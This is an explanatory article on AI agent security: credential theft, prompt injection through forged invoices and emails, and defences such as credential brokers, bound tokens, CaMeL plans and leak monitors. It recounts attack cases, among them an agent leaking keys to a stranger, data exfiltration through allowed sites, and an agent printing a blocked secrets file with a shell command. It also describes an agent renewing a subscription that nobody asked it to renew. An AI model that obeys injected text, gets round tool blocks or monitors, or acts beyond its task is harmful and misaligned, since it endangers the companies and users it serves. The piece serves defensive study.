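An employee who clicks on a bad link may realise it and call the IT department. An agent may not raise an alarm, or may raise it where the attacker can see it. In Okta's tests, one agent warned about a leaked token in a chat that the attacker could read. But the program around an agent can save everything the agent read and every request it made, while no company can record an employee's thoughts. If the company keeps that record, someone who reads it could see which email led to a payment. Service accounts are easier to monitor because they usually make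 the same few requests every day, so an unusual one stands out.

### Cutting off access

A company can disable an employee's account or revoke an agent's credentials in minutes if it knows which ones to revoke and what else depends on them. Borrowed identities also make revocation harder. Disabling the clerk's login to stop the agent also locks out the clerk, and disabling a shared service account stops every program that uses it. The person on duty may hesitate or not know whom to ask. According to Aembit's *Agent Identity Report*, only 9% of organisations say their identity team is responsible for managing agents' access.

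Nobody seems to have published how long companies take to revoke an agent's keys. The nearest evidence is on rotation, the routine replacement of keys. A third of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey didn't know how often they rotated agents' credentials, and 9% said rarely or never. Service accounts have the same problem. IT Brief New Zealand reports Tenable's finding that 65% of organisations had unused or unrotated cloud credentials, and that 17% of the unused credentials carried critical administrator rights.

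Agents can be fixed faster than a workforce can be trained, because one model update reaches every customer, while the hospital's training barely helped. But a new model doesn't fix a company's own mistakes, such as giving an agent too much access, and it may stop one kind of lure but not others.

### The three compared

These tests don't cover some differences between agents and employees. An employee may sell a password or steal data before leaving, but nobody can bribe an agent or recruit one with a grudge. That advantage is limited because carelessness costs companies more than malice does. DTEX attributes $10.3 million of the $19.5 million average annual cost of insider incidents to negligence. An agent also doesn't get tired, but it may answer an attacker overnight and send out hundreds of files before anyone notices.

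| | Employee | Service account | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much access does it have? | Far more than the job uses, but usually for one role | Often too much, sometimes left in place after the work has ended | Often an employee's or a service account's, and sometimes several people's; a company could limit it to one task |
| How easy is it to deceive? | 1.8% to 30.8% clicked, depending on the email | Nobody can persuade it, but a thief can use its key | From no failures to most emails, depending on the model and the lure; hidden text is an extra risk |
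| How soon does the company notice misuse? | Sometimes at once, if the employee reports it | Unusual requests stand out if someone is watching | Not measured; a full record is possible, but many logs don't identify the agent |
| How quickly can the company stop and repair it? | Disabling an account is quick, but training helps little | Revoking a key is quick unless many systems share it | Not measured; one update can fix many copies, but borrowed identities make it harder to cut off |

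## Can an agent work without ever seeing its credentials?

An agent can use most services without seeing its credentials. A separate component can hold the accounts agent's cloud key and add it to each request, so that neither the language model nor the program around it has the key. Companies are often slow to cut off a stolen credential, so it helps if a thief can't get one. Several simpler measures leave the credential visible to the agent but make a stolen copy less useful.

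### Vaults and short-lived tokens

The smallest step is to move secrets from files to a vault. This would prevent many of the leaks that GitGuardian and Radware found, because a published configuration file would contain only the secret's name. But an agent that can run commands on the same machine may still be able to read the secret from the memory of the program that uses it.

The program also needs a credential to open the vault, and a thief can steal that instead if it sits in a file. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this. The document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The platform that runs the agent checks facts it can observe for itself, such as which software is running and where, and then issues a credential that soon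 expires, so the company doesn't have to put a secret in place beforehand. SPIFFE, a widely used identity framework, already issues credentials this way to ordinary software.

Because these credentials expire by themselves, they protect companies that forget to revoke them. LiteLLM's master key leaked in May and still worked when an attacker used it in October. A token that lasted an hour would have expired long before then. It would also have expired before most of the misuse of the company key that Read and McCarthy followed, because the thief barely used that key until the fourth day.

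Short token lifetimes help less against a fast thief. In hrbrmstr's honeypots, a machine tried stolen AWS keys within ten seconds. An hour-long token stolen at a random moment has half an hour left on average. The thief in Read and McCarthy's case eventually made about 27,000 model requests an hour, and at that rate could have made roughly 13,000 in half an hour. That is a small fraction of the 800,000 the thief made, but still enough to run up a noticeable bill.

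### Tokens that work at only one service

Suppose the accounts agent converts currencies with an outside tool whose owner is dishonest. The agent sends the tool a token with every request. If the company's file store accepts the same token, the owner can use it to read the contracts. To prevent this, the token can specify its audience, the one service that should accept it. The file store then refuses a token meant for the currency tool.

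For servers that use its authorisation rules, the Model Context Protocol requires the agent's side to say which server it wants a token for, and each server to check that the tokens it receives were meant for it. Developers still widely leave out both steps, according to WorkOS. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* says that restricting a token's audience, meaning the servers intended to accept it, has proved "prohibitively cumbersome" for many deployments, and recommends binding the token to its sender as a sturdier protection. An audience limit also doesn't stop a thief from using the token at the service it names.

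### Tokens bound to a key

DPoP makes a copied token useless without a private key that the thief would have to steal separately. It works as follows:

1. The agent's program creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. When it asks for a token, it signs the request with the private key. The server that issues tokens writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
3. With each later request, the program sends the token and a freshly signed note. The note states the web address, the type of request, the time and a unique number.
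4. The service checks the signature against the fingerprint, and refuses the request if they don't match.

A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign a new note. An old note soon expires, and a service that records each note's unique number can reject a note it has already seen. WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) lists other ways tokens leak, such as through malicious browser extensions and proxies that decrypt traffic, and the same protection applies to tokens stolen in those ways.

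The signed note doesn't cover the contents of the request, so a malicious proxy between the accounts agent and the payment provider could change the amount without changing the address. Kasselman and colleagues describe a related method, HTTP Message Signatures, that also signs a fingerprint of the contents, so the provider would detect the change.

Mutual TLS binds a token to a key at a lower level, in the secure connection itself. When a browser opens a secure connection, normally only the website proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the connecting program does too, and the service accepts the token only over a connection that uses the certificate the token is bound to. This works well inside a company's own network but less well through load balancers and gateways. They end one secure connection and open another, so the connection that reaches the service identifies the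 gateway rather than the agent. The IETF recommends DPoP where mutual TLS isn't practical, for example in applications that run in a browser.

With either method, the key has to be harder to steal than the token. If the program keeps both in the same folder, an infostealer will take both. A security chip can hold the private key and sign with it without releasing it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes building agent logins around such hardware, modeled on passkeys, the phishing-resistant replacement for passwords. But malware that runs with the user's permissions, like the Nx script, may still be able to get signatures from the chip for as long as the malware stays on the machine.

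### Naming both the person and the agent

An agent's request often passes through several programs. The accounts agent might call a tool server, which calls the file store. The easiest way to build this is for the tool server to forward the token it received, but then every program along the way holds a token that works at the file store. The Model Context Protocol forbids tool servers from forwarding tokens this way.

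In a token exchange, the tool server instead sends the agent's token to the authorisation server, which issues a new token for the file store. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a design in which the token has one field for the person who delegated the work and another for the agent. The file store's log can then show that the accounts agent opened a contract for a particular clerk, which a log can't show when the agent uses the clerk's login. The file store can also refuse a request that the clerk wouldn't be allowed to make. That check would have protected the salaries in the earlier example, where an employee got an agent to query a database that the employee couldn't open.

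The exchange can narrow the token further by issuing a transaction token, which covers one operation and its details, such as the amount of a payment. An attacker who finds one in a crash report can't raise the amount or use it for another payment. But if the original request came from a forged invoice, the transaction token will contain the forged details.

Token exchange has been an internet standard for years, but the Model Context Protocol doesn't specify how a tool server should use it. *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, says every company connecting these systems is improvising at this point.

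### One cloud request through a broker

With all of these measures, the agent's program still holds something that an attacker can try to steal. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) point out in *CapSeal* that an agent that holds a key can both use it and reveal it. A vault gives the key to the agent's program. A credential broker keeps the key and sends the request itself, so the agent can use the key but can't reveal it.

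*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare, puts a broker in a separate container beside each agent. Suppose the accounts agent uses a broker like this to file a paid invoice in the company's cloud storage.

1. The model outputs a request to save the file. It gives a file name and the label of a connection, "cloud-records".
2. The agent's program sends the request to the broker at an address that works only on the local machine. The request contains no credential.
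3. The broker checks that this agent may use "cloud-records" and that the request is going to the storage service listed for that connection. It also checks the size of the file and how many requests the agent has made recently.
4. The broker adds the cloud credential, or signs the request with it, and sends the request to the storage service.
5. The storage service saves the file and replies. The broker logs the request and passes the reply back.
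6. The program adds "file saved" to the conversation.

An attacker who reads the whole conversation learns the supplier's name, the amount, the file name and the label "cloud-records". These details could help someone forge a convincing invoice. But the label is useless on any other computer, and the key appears nowhere in the text. The key isn't in the agent's environment variables or files either, so the agent can't print it even if it follows a hidden instruction to do so.

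A broker leaves two gaps. First, some cloud services will create a new access key on request and return it in the reply. The broker has to block that operation, or the agent will receive a key. Second, a broker protects only the credentials that the company has put in it. Pinchy, Varonis' test agent, gave away cloud keys and passwords that it had found in old emails, and a broker would not have protected them.

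### Sixteen probes

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a working broker on 27 September 2026. The researchers work for Corvic AI, which built the broker and calls it a vault. Code running on Corvic's platform gets only a connection's label, and the vault adds the secret to requests sent to that connection's listed address.

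The researchers ran 16 probes in seven areas, having written down beforehand what each should find. All 16 came out as expected. The main checks were these:

| What the test code did | What a secure system should do | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked GitHub for the account's details without supplying a credential | Let the request succeed, because the vault adds the credential | It succeeded |
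| Searched 20 environment variables | Contain no secrets | It found none |
| Looked in 12 places where programs usually store credentials | Contain no credential files | None of the files existed |
| Inspected its own request before sending it | Show no credential | It found none |
| Sent requests to three sites that repeat back whatever they receive | Send those sites no credential | None came back |
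| Called OpenAI's service with only the GitHub connection attached | Send no credential, so that OpenAI refuses | OpenAI refused |
| Asked for the machine's own cloud identity, at Amazon's and Google's usual addresses | Give no answer | Both requests timed out |

The successful GitHub request is important, because without it the other results could simply have meant that the test code had no network access.

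One connection, to the economic data service FRED, failed. FRED expects its key in the web address, but the vault had been set up to put it in a header, so FRED rejected the request. No secret leaked, and the researchers scored this failure separately from the 16 security probes. It shows that a company that stores every key safely still has to configure each service correctly.

Sixteen probes can show that this kind of separation works in a real product, at least for one service on one day, but not how often it fails. If the probes had been a random sample of all the ways a secret might escape, 16 passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%. But the researchers chose the probes rather than sampling them at random, so even that limit doesn't hold.

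Kenney and colleagues didn't test some routes that attackers would probably try, such as an approved service redirecting a request elsewhere or an attacker taking over an approved service. EchoLeak got past one of Microsoft's protections in a similar way, through an approved service that fetched outside addresses. Kenney and colleagues also didn't verify how the vault encrypts its secrets or isolates customers from each other, and no independent team has tried to break in yet.

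### The agent can still ask

A broker helps least when the agent has been deceived, a case none of the probes covered. If a forged invoice leads the accounts agent to request a payment, the request passes the broker's checks because the agent and connection are permitted and the payment provider is the right one. The broker adds the key, and the money goes to the attacker. According to *Caging the Agents*, someone who takes over the agent gets access to the broker but not to the secrets behind it.

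Kenney and colleagues estimated how much their design reduces various risks. They scored each threat from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiplied the two. These are some of their scores:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| The agent sends a credential to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
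| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A connection has more access than it needs | 20 | 15 |

The scores are the researchers' judgements of their own product, but their order is believable because the vault protects most against theft and least against excessive access. A key that can delete every record can still do so when a broker adds it to the request. The score for prompt injection may be too high, because a broker prevents an injected instruction from revealing the agent's keys but does nothing to stop it from redirecting a payment. Kenney and colleagues suggest running an established set of injection attacks against an agent that uses a vault, which would measure the protection directly.

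A broker does make a successful attack less valuable. An attacker who steers the agent can't sell its cloud key to a ransomware gang or use it from another computer months later. They can do only what the broker permits, and only while the agent keeps following their instructions. This lowers *V* in the earlier calculation, sometimes by a lot. The reduction is smallest for an agent that can make payments, because the attacker doesn't need to resell anything.

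### One place to attack

A company that removes keys from its agents has to store them somewhere else. An AI gateway is already a broker for model keys, and the attacks on LiteLLM show the risk of keeping many keys behind one piece of software. Hosting platforms carry the same risk. Kenney and colleagues cite an earlier case from June 2024, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, found that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored. It advised users to replace their keys, though the disclosure doesn't establish how many the intruder took.

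*Caging the Agents* proposes giving each agent its own broker with only that agent's credentials, so that an attacker who breaks into one broker gets only one agent's keys. But the company then has more copies of the broker software to update, and if all the brokers run the same software, one flaw may expose them all. Short-lived tokens help more reliably. If the broker requests a new token for each job, an intruder finds few stored keys worth copying, although someone who controls the broker can request tokens too.

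An agent can't use many older services without seeing a credential, because they accept only a password or a permanent API key. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that the agent prove its identity to a broker with a modern credential, which is then exchanged for whatever the old service accepts. The old service still can't distinguish the company from a thief who has copied the key, but the key is much easier to replace because only the broker needs a copy.

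I would expect the broker to be worth its risks for most companies, given how many keys currently sit in files that nobody guards.

### Standards in late 2026

Authorisation remains optional in the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 revision, but servers that use it must follow fairly strict rules. They must check that each token was issued for them, and publish details of where agents can get one. The revision also discourages an older method by which agents registered themselves automatically with an authorisation server. Instead, an agent's maker publishes a document about the agent at a fixed web address, where the authorisation server can read it. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that the revision clarifies how an agent can ask for more permissions partway through a task without losing the ones it has.

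The IETF's work is at an earlier stage. A draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, AWS and Okta, states that a language model "MUST NOT" have access to an agent's credentials. The draft mainly explains how to combine existing protocols and proposes no new ones. An IETF working group adopted it and replaced it with its own version in September 2026. The rule binds nobody until the group finishes, and it may not bind anyone even then, because the original draft was meant only to be informational.

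NIST began with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST plans to build a demonstration with commercial products and publish a practice guide. The first project covers agents inside companies but not unknown agents from elsewhere, which are harder to identify.

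In September, NIST (2026) also finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens, including how to issue, verify and revoke them (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. In mid-November it was still open for comments, according to the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The practice guide had not yet appeared.

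### How many companies use these defences?

Reliable figures on how many agents use bound tokens or a broker are scarce. The closest, Astrix's finding that 8.5% of Model Context Protocol servers used OAuth, predates the July revision and doesn't measure either practice.

Written accounts also suggest that many agents lack these defences. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research, finds that agent software still handles secrets in improvised ways, especially when several agents work together. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, says the identity systems that agents depend on are still maturing. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that an official, Doug Cossa, said the US government has no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies.

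Consumers may be the last to stop giving agents their passwords. NIST's *Back to the Future* says that this practice has quickly become common. It makes it hard for a website to tell the agent from its owner. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has begun working on separate logins for agents, but the work is still at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords until the secure option is also easy to use.

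## How can the damage from a deceived agent be limited?

If a forged invoice fools the accounts agent, a credential broker won't stop the payment. The company's loss then depends on limits that hold even when the model is wrong. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, suggests identifying the most serious action an agent can complete before an independent decision is needed. For the accounts agent, that is a $10,000 payment, repeated for as long as the invoices keep coming.

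### Access for one task

Companies usually apply least privilege to an account, which keeps the same permissions all day. OpenAI recommends applying it to each task instead, so that the agent's credentials cover only the work someone has given it. If told to "pay the invoices due this week", the accounts agent would get access to the mailbox, the purchase orders and the payment system, but could not delete files or edit supplier records.

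In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may be permitted, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Checking the renewal against the agent's assigned task would catch this, but a spending limit wouldn't.

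An agent limited to its original task has to stop and ask when legitimate work goes beyond it, and OpenAI warns that too much friction drives employees to tools with fewer controls. Permissions also go out of date, because an update may let a connector that can only read files today change them. If the company discovers an attack, someone has to both end the task and revoke the token, because ending the task may leave the token valid at another service, and revoking it doesn't stop work already under way.

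Narrow access reduces what an attacker can gain from the agent, but it does little to stop the agent from paying a forged invoice, because paying invoices is part of its task.

### Access that depends on who asked

Varonis, whose test agent gave away passwords despite strict instructions, recommends basing the agent's access on what triggered the task. The agent would have access to one set of data when responding to an email from a verified colleague, a smaller set for an email from an outsider, and another for a direct message from its user. If that rule had covered mailbox searches, "Dan" would have received nothing even if he had fully persuaded Pinchy, because an email from an unknown Gmail address wouldn't have given Pinchy access to the messages that contained the keys.

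This is awkward for the accounts agent, because invoices come from outsiders and the agent needs internal records to check them. The company could let the agent open only a supplier's own orders when it handles that supplier's email. But the rule fails if an attacker has taken over the supplier's real account. It can also fail when a colleague forwards a suspicious invoice and asks whether it is genuine, because the request comes from a trusted person but includes text written by a stranger.

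Varonis also suggests that the agent should need a person's approval before it emails an address for the first time. This would have stopped both of Pinchy's leaks, but it would also delay the first email to every new contact. A patient attacker could get around the rule by asking a harmless question, waiting for someone to approve the reply, and asking for the contract a week later.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

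Many useful agents can read private data, take in text from an attacker, or send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by never giving an agent all three abilities. Willison distrusts products that are supposed to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this from stolen data to harmful actions. Until models can reliably refuse injected instructions, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

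- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised by a person or some other reliable check. The wider rule suits the accounts agent better than Willison's, because a payment to a thief is a loss even if no data leaves the company. The accounts agent has all three properties, so the company would have to remove one.

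| What the company removes | How the accounts agent would then work | What this costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrustworthy input | It reads invoices only from suppliers the company has verified | New suppliers have to wait, and a hacked supplier can still get in |
| Sensitive access | It sorts and summarises invoices but can't open contracts or the payment system | Someone else has to check and pay the invoices |
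| Outside action | It prepares payments and replies for a person to release | Someone has to review every one |

Meta also allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session, as long as it does not switch back. For example, an agent could research a supplier on the web, then lose its connection before it opens internal records. Any hidden instruction it picked up would still be in the conversation, so the agent would also have to lose the ability to change those records.

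The rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. Meta also concedes that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Lists of permitted destinations

A company can also restrict where the agent sends data. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released for ChatGPT in June 2026 to limit the requests that ChatGPT can send to outside addresses. A hidden instruction can still reach the model and distort its answer, but the attacker has fewer ways to get data out. OpenAI's security chief said that users lose some functions in this mode and that it is meant for people at higher risk. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined data thief.

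Restricting an agent to a list of permitted sites doesn't prevent data theft if an attacker can collect data at one of them. Willison describes four cases, all demonstrations by researchers.

| Product and date of the report | What the rules permitted | How the data got out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Images from a domain on Salesforce's list | The domain had expired, so the researchers registered it |
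| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | A default list of websites | One of the sites lets anyone collect incoming requests |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Anthropic's own programming interface | The agent uploaded files there with the attacker's key, so they went to the attacker's account |
| Claude's web fetch tool, July 2026 | Links on pages that the tool had already opened | A website had the agent spell out the user's name, one link per letter |

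The Cowork case is the most worrying for the accounts agent. If the company lets the agent connect to its cloud provider's address, an attacker may be able to open an account with the same provider and receive files there. The company therefore has to restrict the agent to the company's own account at that provider. A broker that adds the company's key to every request can help.

In the Antigravity case, the program blocked its file-reading tool from opening a file of secrets, so the model printed the file with a shell command. Restricting one tool does little to limit damage if the agent has another that can do the same thing.

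For payments, the equivalent is a list of approved payees, which stopped every forbidden transfer in APort's test.

### Approval by habit

Most of these measures rely on a person to decide on exceptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that people are careless, but a controlled test provides stronger evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

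Anthropic ran the same commands through its automated classifier, which reviews each action, and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Human reviewers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both checks would have blocked 943 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and its testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. A clerk who releases the company's money may be more careful. People also seem to pay more attention to some requests than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. They probably rejected many of those plans because they wanted something else, but they must at least have looked at them. A clerk might check one daily list of payees and amounts more carefully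 than 40 separate pop-ups. OpenAI also advises showing reviewers an action's effect and destination, not just the name of a familiar service.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test AI models with and without an automated check, using 72 scenarios with hidden instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the check on, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. OpenAI's version of the check made more difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated its check.

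Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for gaps in the classifier itself. Anthropic used Apollo's findings to strengthen the classifier, whose miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Willison accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval but wants more independent evidence. A software package could include instructions for the agent to download test files with a second program that steals data, and a classifier could mistake this for ordinary setup. OpenAI advises companies never to rely on a reviewing model alone to prevent anything that must not happen automatically, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

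### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

Developers can also design the agent so that text from outsiders can't control what it does. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. Their principle, which Willison quotes elsewhere, is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They accept that such an agent can't do every task.

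CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the plan. With CaMeL, the accounts agent would pay an invoice like this:

1. The "privileged" model receives the request from the finance department and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes the whole plan as a short program, which finds the invoices, looks up the matching orders and pays.
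2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step requires reading an invoice, the interpreter passes the text to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. That model returns a value, such as an amount.
4. The interpreter labels the value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from the value keeps track of that origin.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

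An invoice with a hidden instruction to email the contracts to a stranger can't add that step, because the model that writes the plan never reads the invoice. The invoice can still change a value. If the quarantined model returns the attacker's account number, the plan will pay the attacker without departing from a single step. Only the policy check can prevent this. Nikolaou and colleagues give a suitable rule:

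**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

**AG** means "at every point on every possible path". The rule forbids sending money if an untrusted source has influenced either the recipient or the amount. The accounts agent would have to take the account number from the supplier's record and the amount from the purchase order. An electricity bill, whose amount nobody knows in advance, would need a person to approve it or a looser rule. The agent also couldn't follow a legitimate letter that explained a new way to pay, because the plan would already be fixed.

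### What CaMeL and its successors achieve

Early tests of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted attacks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) report that CaMeL was much more secure in those tests than simpler defences, such as marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it, and completed only modestly fewer tasks. They then tested CaMeL with newer models, in a version of AgentDojo where one agent hands out work to several others. Each figure below is the share of 949 attacks that succeeded.

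| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, one agent fetched job applications from a database that contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent put a summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The third agent sent the summary to the right colleague, then emailed it to the attacker. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension, sends data separately from instructions, and its interpreter refuses any instruction that contains text from a tool.

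This security makes agents considerably less useful. On another benchmark, with 112 multi-step tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. A company that used GPT-5.5 would have accepted this loss for no measurable gain in security, since none of these attacks fooled the model even without protection. GPT-5.5 is not necessarily immune, however, because defences tested only on fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt, as *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also notes.

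Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's policies, so their results show the effect of the fixed plan alone. They didn't test how often the labels would catch a changed account number, which is the accounts agent's main problem.

CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks the whole plan before the agent takes any step. CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "every ticket you open must eventually be closed". CaMeLoT turns the plan into a map of possible states and checks every path through it. If a path breaks a rule, the model gets a description of that path and can repair the plan. A plan that paid an invoice before matching it to an order would fail this check before the agent opened any mail. The method simplifies loops, however, so it may reject some safe plans.

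Odersky and colleagues had the agent write its actions in a programming language whose compiler rejects unsafe code. The agent's code can process a secret, for instance by having a trusted model summarise a confidential report, but the compiler rejects code that prints the secret or sends it anywhere. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret leaked. Without this protection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11.

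The compiler had little effect on how well agents did their tasks. They scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than usual on simulated customer service and solved 41.7% of coding problems instead of 43.3%. The compiler can't control what an outside program does once the agent has permission to start it, so the company still has to choose those programs carefully.

Agents that operate a screen are much harder to protect this way because they normally look at each page before deciding where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the planning model prepares for many possible screens in advance. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The paper reports that this design retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models. That figure comes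 from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. The protected version completed 62 of them given five attempts at each, but only 31 on the first attempt.

An attacker can also exploit a fixed plan with many branches by steering the agent into one of them. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's website. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's code and using a second model to check, but neither reliably stopped such attacks.

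### Catching a leak in progress

If prevention fails, the company may still be able to notice the agent giving away a secret. In June 2026, Chauhan and Revankar tested three ways to detect such leaks in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*.

A probe examines the numbers inside the model while it processes a request, before it writes anything. Chauhan and Revankar first recorded the normal pattern on 500 harmless prompts. For a new prompt, they measured how far the pattern in each of the model's later layers departed from normal:

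D = √( Σᵢ (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ² )

Here *zᵢ* is one of the numbers in the layer, and *μᵢ* and *σᵢ* are its usual average and spread. A small classifier combined these distances into a score. On Qwen-2.5 7B, a small open model, the probe ranked an attack above a harmless prompt 99.8% of the time and raised false alarms on 1.5% of harmless prompts. It also worked when the attacker asked for the secret in encoded form, which defeats many filters that search the output. But a company that rents a model from Anthropic or OpenAI can't see the numbers in its layers, so only the provider could run the probe.

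Canary credentials don't require access to the model. Suppose the agent's context contains *m* real credentials and *k* fake ones, the attacker takes one at random, and the detector misses a leaked fake with probability *β*. The chance of catching the theft is

P = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Canary keys are fake credentials that trigger an alarm when used. If an agent's context contains one real key and four canaries, and 1% of canary uses go undetected, an attacker who tries one key at random has about a 79% chance of being detected. If a broker keeps all the real keys out of the context, every key the attacker can find there is fake, and the chance rises to 99%. The 79% figure does not hold if something in the context reveals which key is real.

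The last method keeps a running total of how much the agent has revealed, to catch an attacker who extracts a password one character at a time. After each reply, a program estimates how many bits about the secret the reply revealed. In 50 invented conversations of 20 turns each, the method caught 90% of the attacks, usually around the ninth turn, while a filter that checked each reply separately caught 12%. With so few conversations, the method's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 78% to 97%.

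This method can't catch a quick theft. The estimate for a single turn can't exceed 4.09 bits, and the limit on the total was 10 bits in the test, so the program could not block anything before the third turn. The attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation.

Together, the monitors caught 94% of single-turn attacks, compared with 71% without the probe, and raised false alarms on 1.8% of 1,000 harmless prompts. At those rates, an agent that received 1,000 harmless messages and one attack each month would produce about 18 false alarms for each real one, and whoever checked the alarms might soon start dismissing them by habit.

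A more serious gap for agents that use tools is that the monitors check what the agent writes in its replies, but not what it puts into a tool call. If someone tricked the accounts agent into sending a password through its email tool, the monitors could miss it. Chauhan and Revankar recommend extending the same checks to tool calls.

### What governments advise

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn in their guide against reviewing an agent's permissions only when it is first deployed. Regular reviews are sensible for any account, but they are too slow to stop a payment that a deceived agent is about to make. Researchers have put more effort into limits that a program enforces each time the agent acts.

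CaMeL partly answers NIST's open question about least privilege for unpredictable agents, because the plan exists before the agent reads any outside text. A program could list the tools in the plan and grant access only to those. This would work less well for an agent that operates a screen, since roughly half of the steps in Foerster and colleagues' plans were alternatives that the agent never used.

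### One fraudulent email

Suppose the forged $8,400 invoice matches a real order and contains hidden text. The text tells the agent to save the attacker's bank details in the supplier's record and to email the contracts folder to an outside address "for verification".

If the agent has broad access and follows the text, the attacker gets the contracts and the $8,400. The altered record will also send payment for the supplier's next genuine invoice to the attacker's account.

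With the measures above, each part of the attack meets a different obstacle:

| What the attacker wants | What stops it | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A change to the supplier's record | The task doesn't include editing records | Another agent or employee who can edit them may be fooled |
| The contracts folder | The email opens only this supplier's orders, and the agent can't write to a new address without approval | Someone may approve the message without reading it |
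| Extra steps in the agent's work | The plan was fixed before the agent read the invoice | The hidden text can still change a value |
| The $8,400 | The account number must come from the supplier's record | The record may already be wrong |

The agent then pays the real supplier the $8,400 that the company already owed. Chauhan and Revankar's monitors would probably not have detected the attack, since the attacker never asked for a password.

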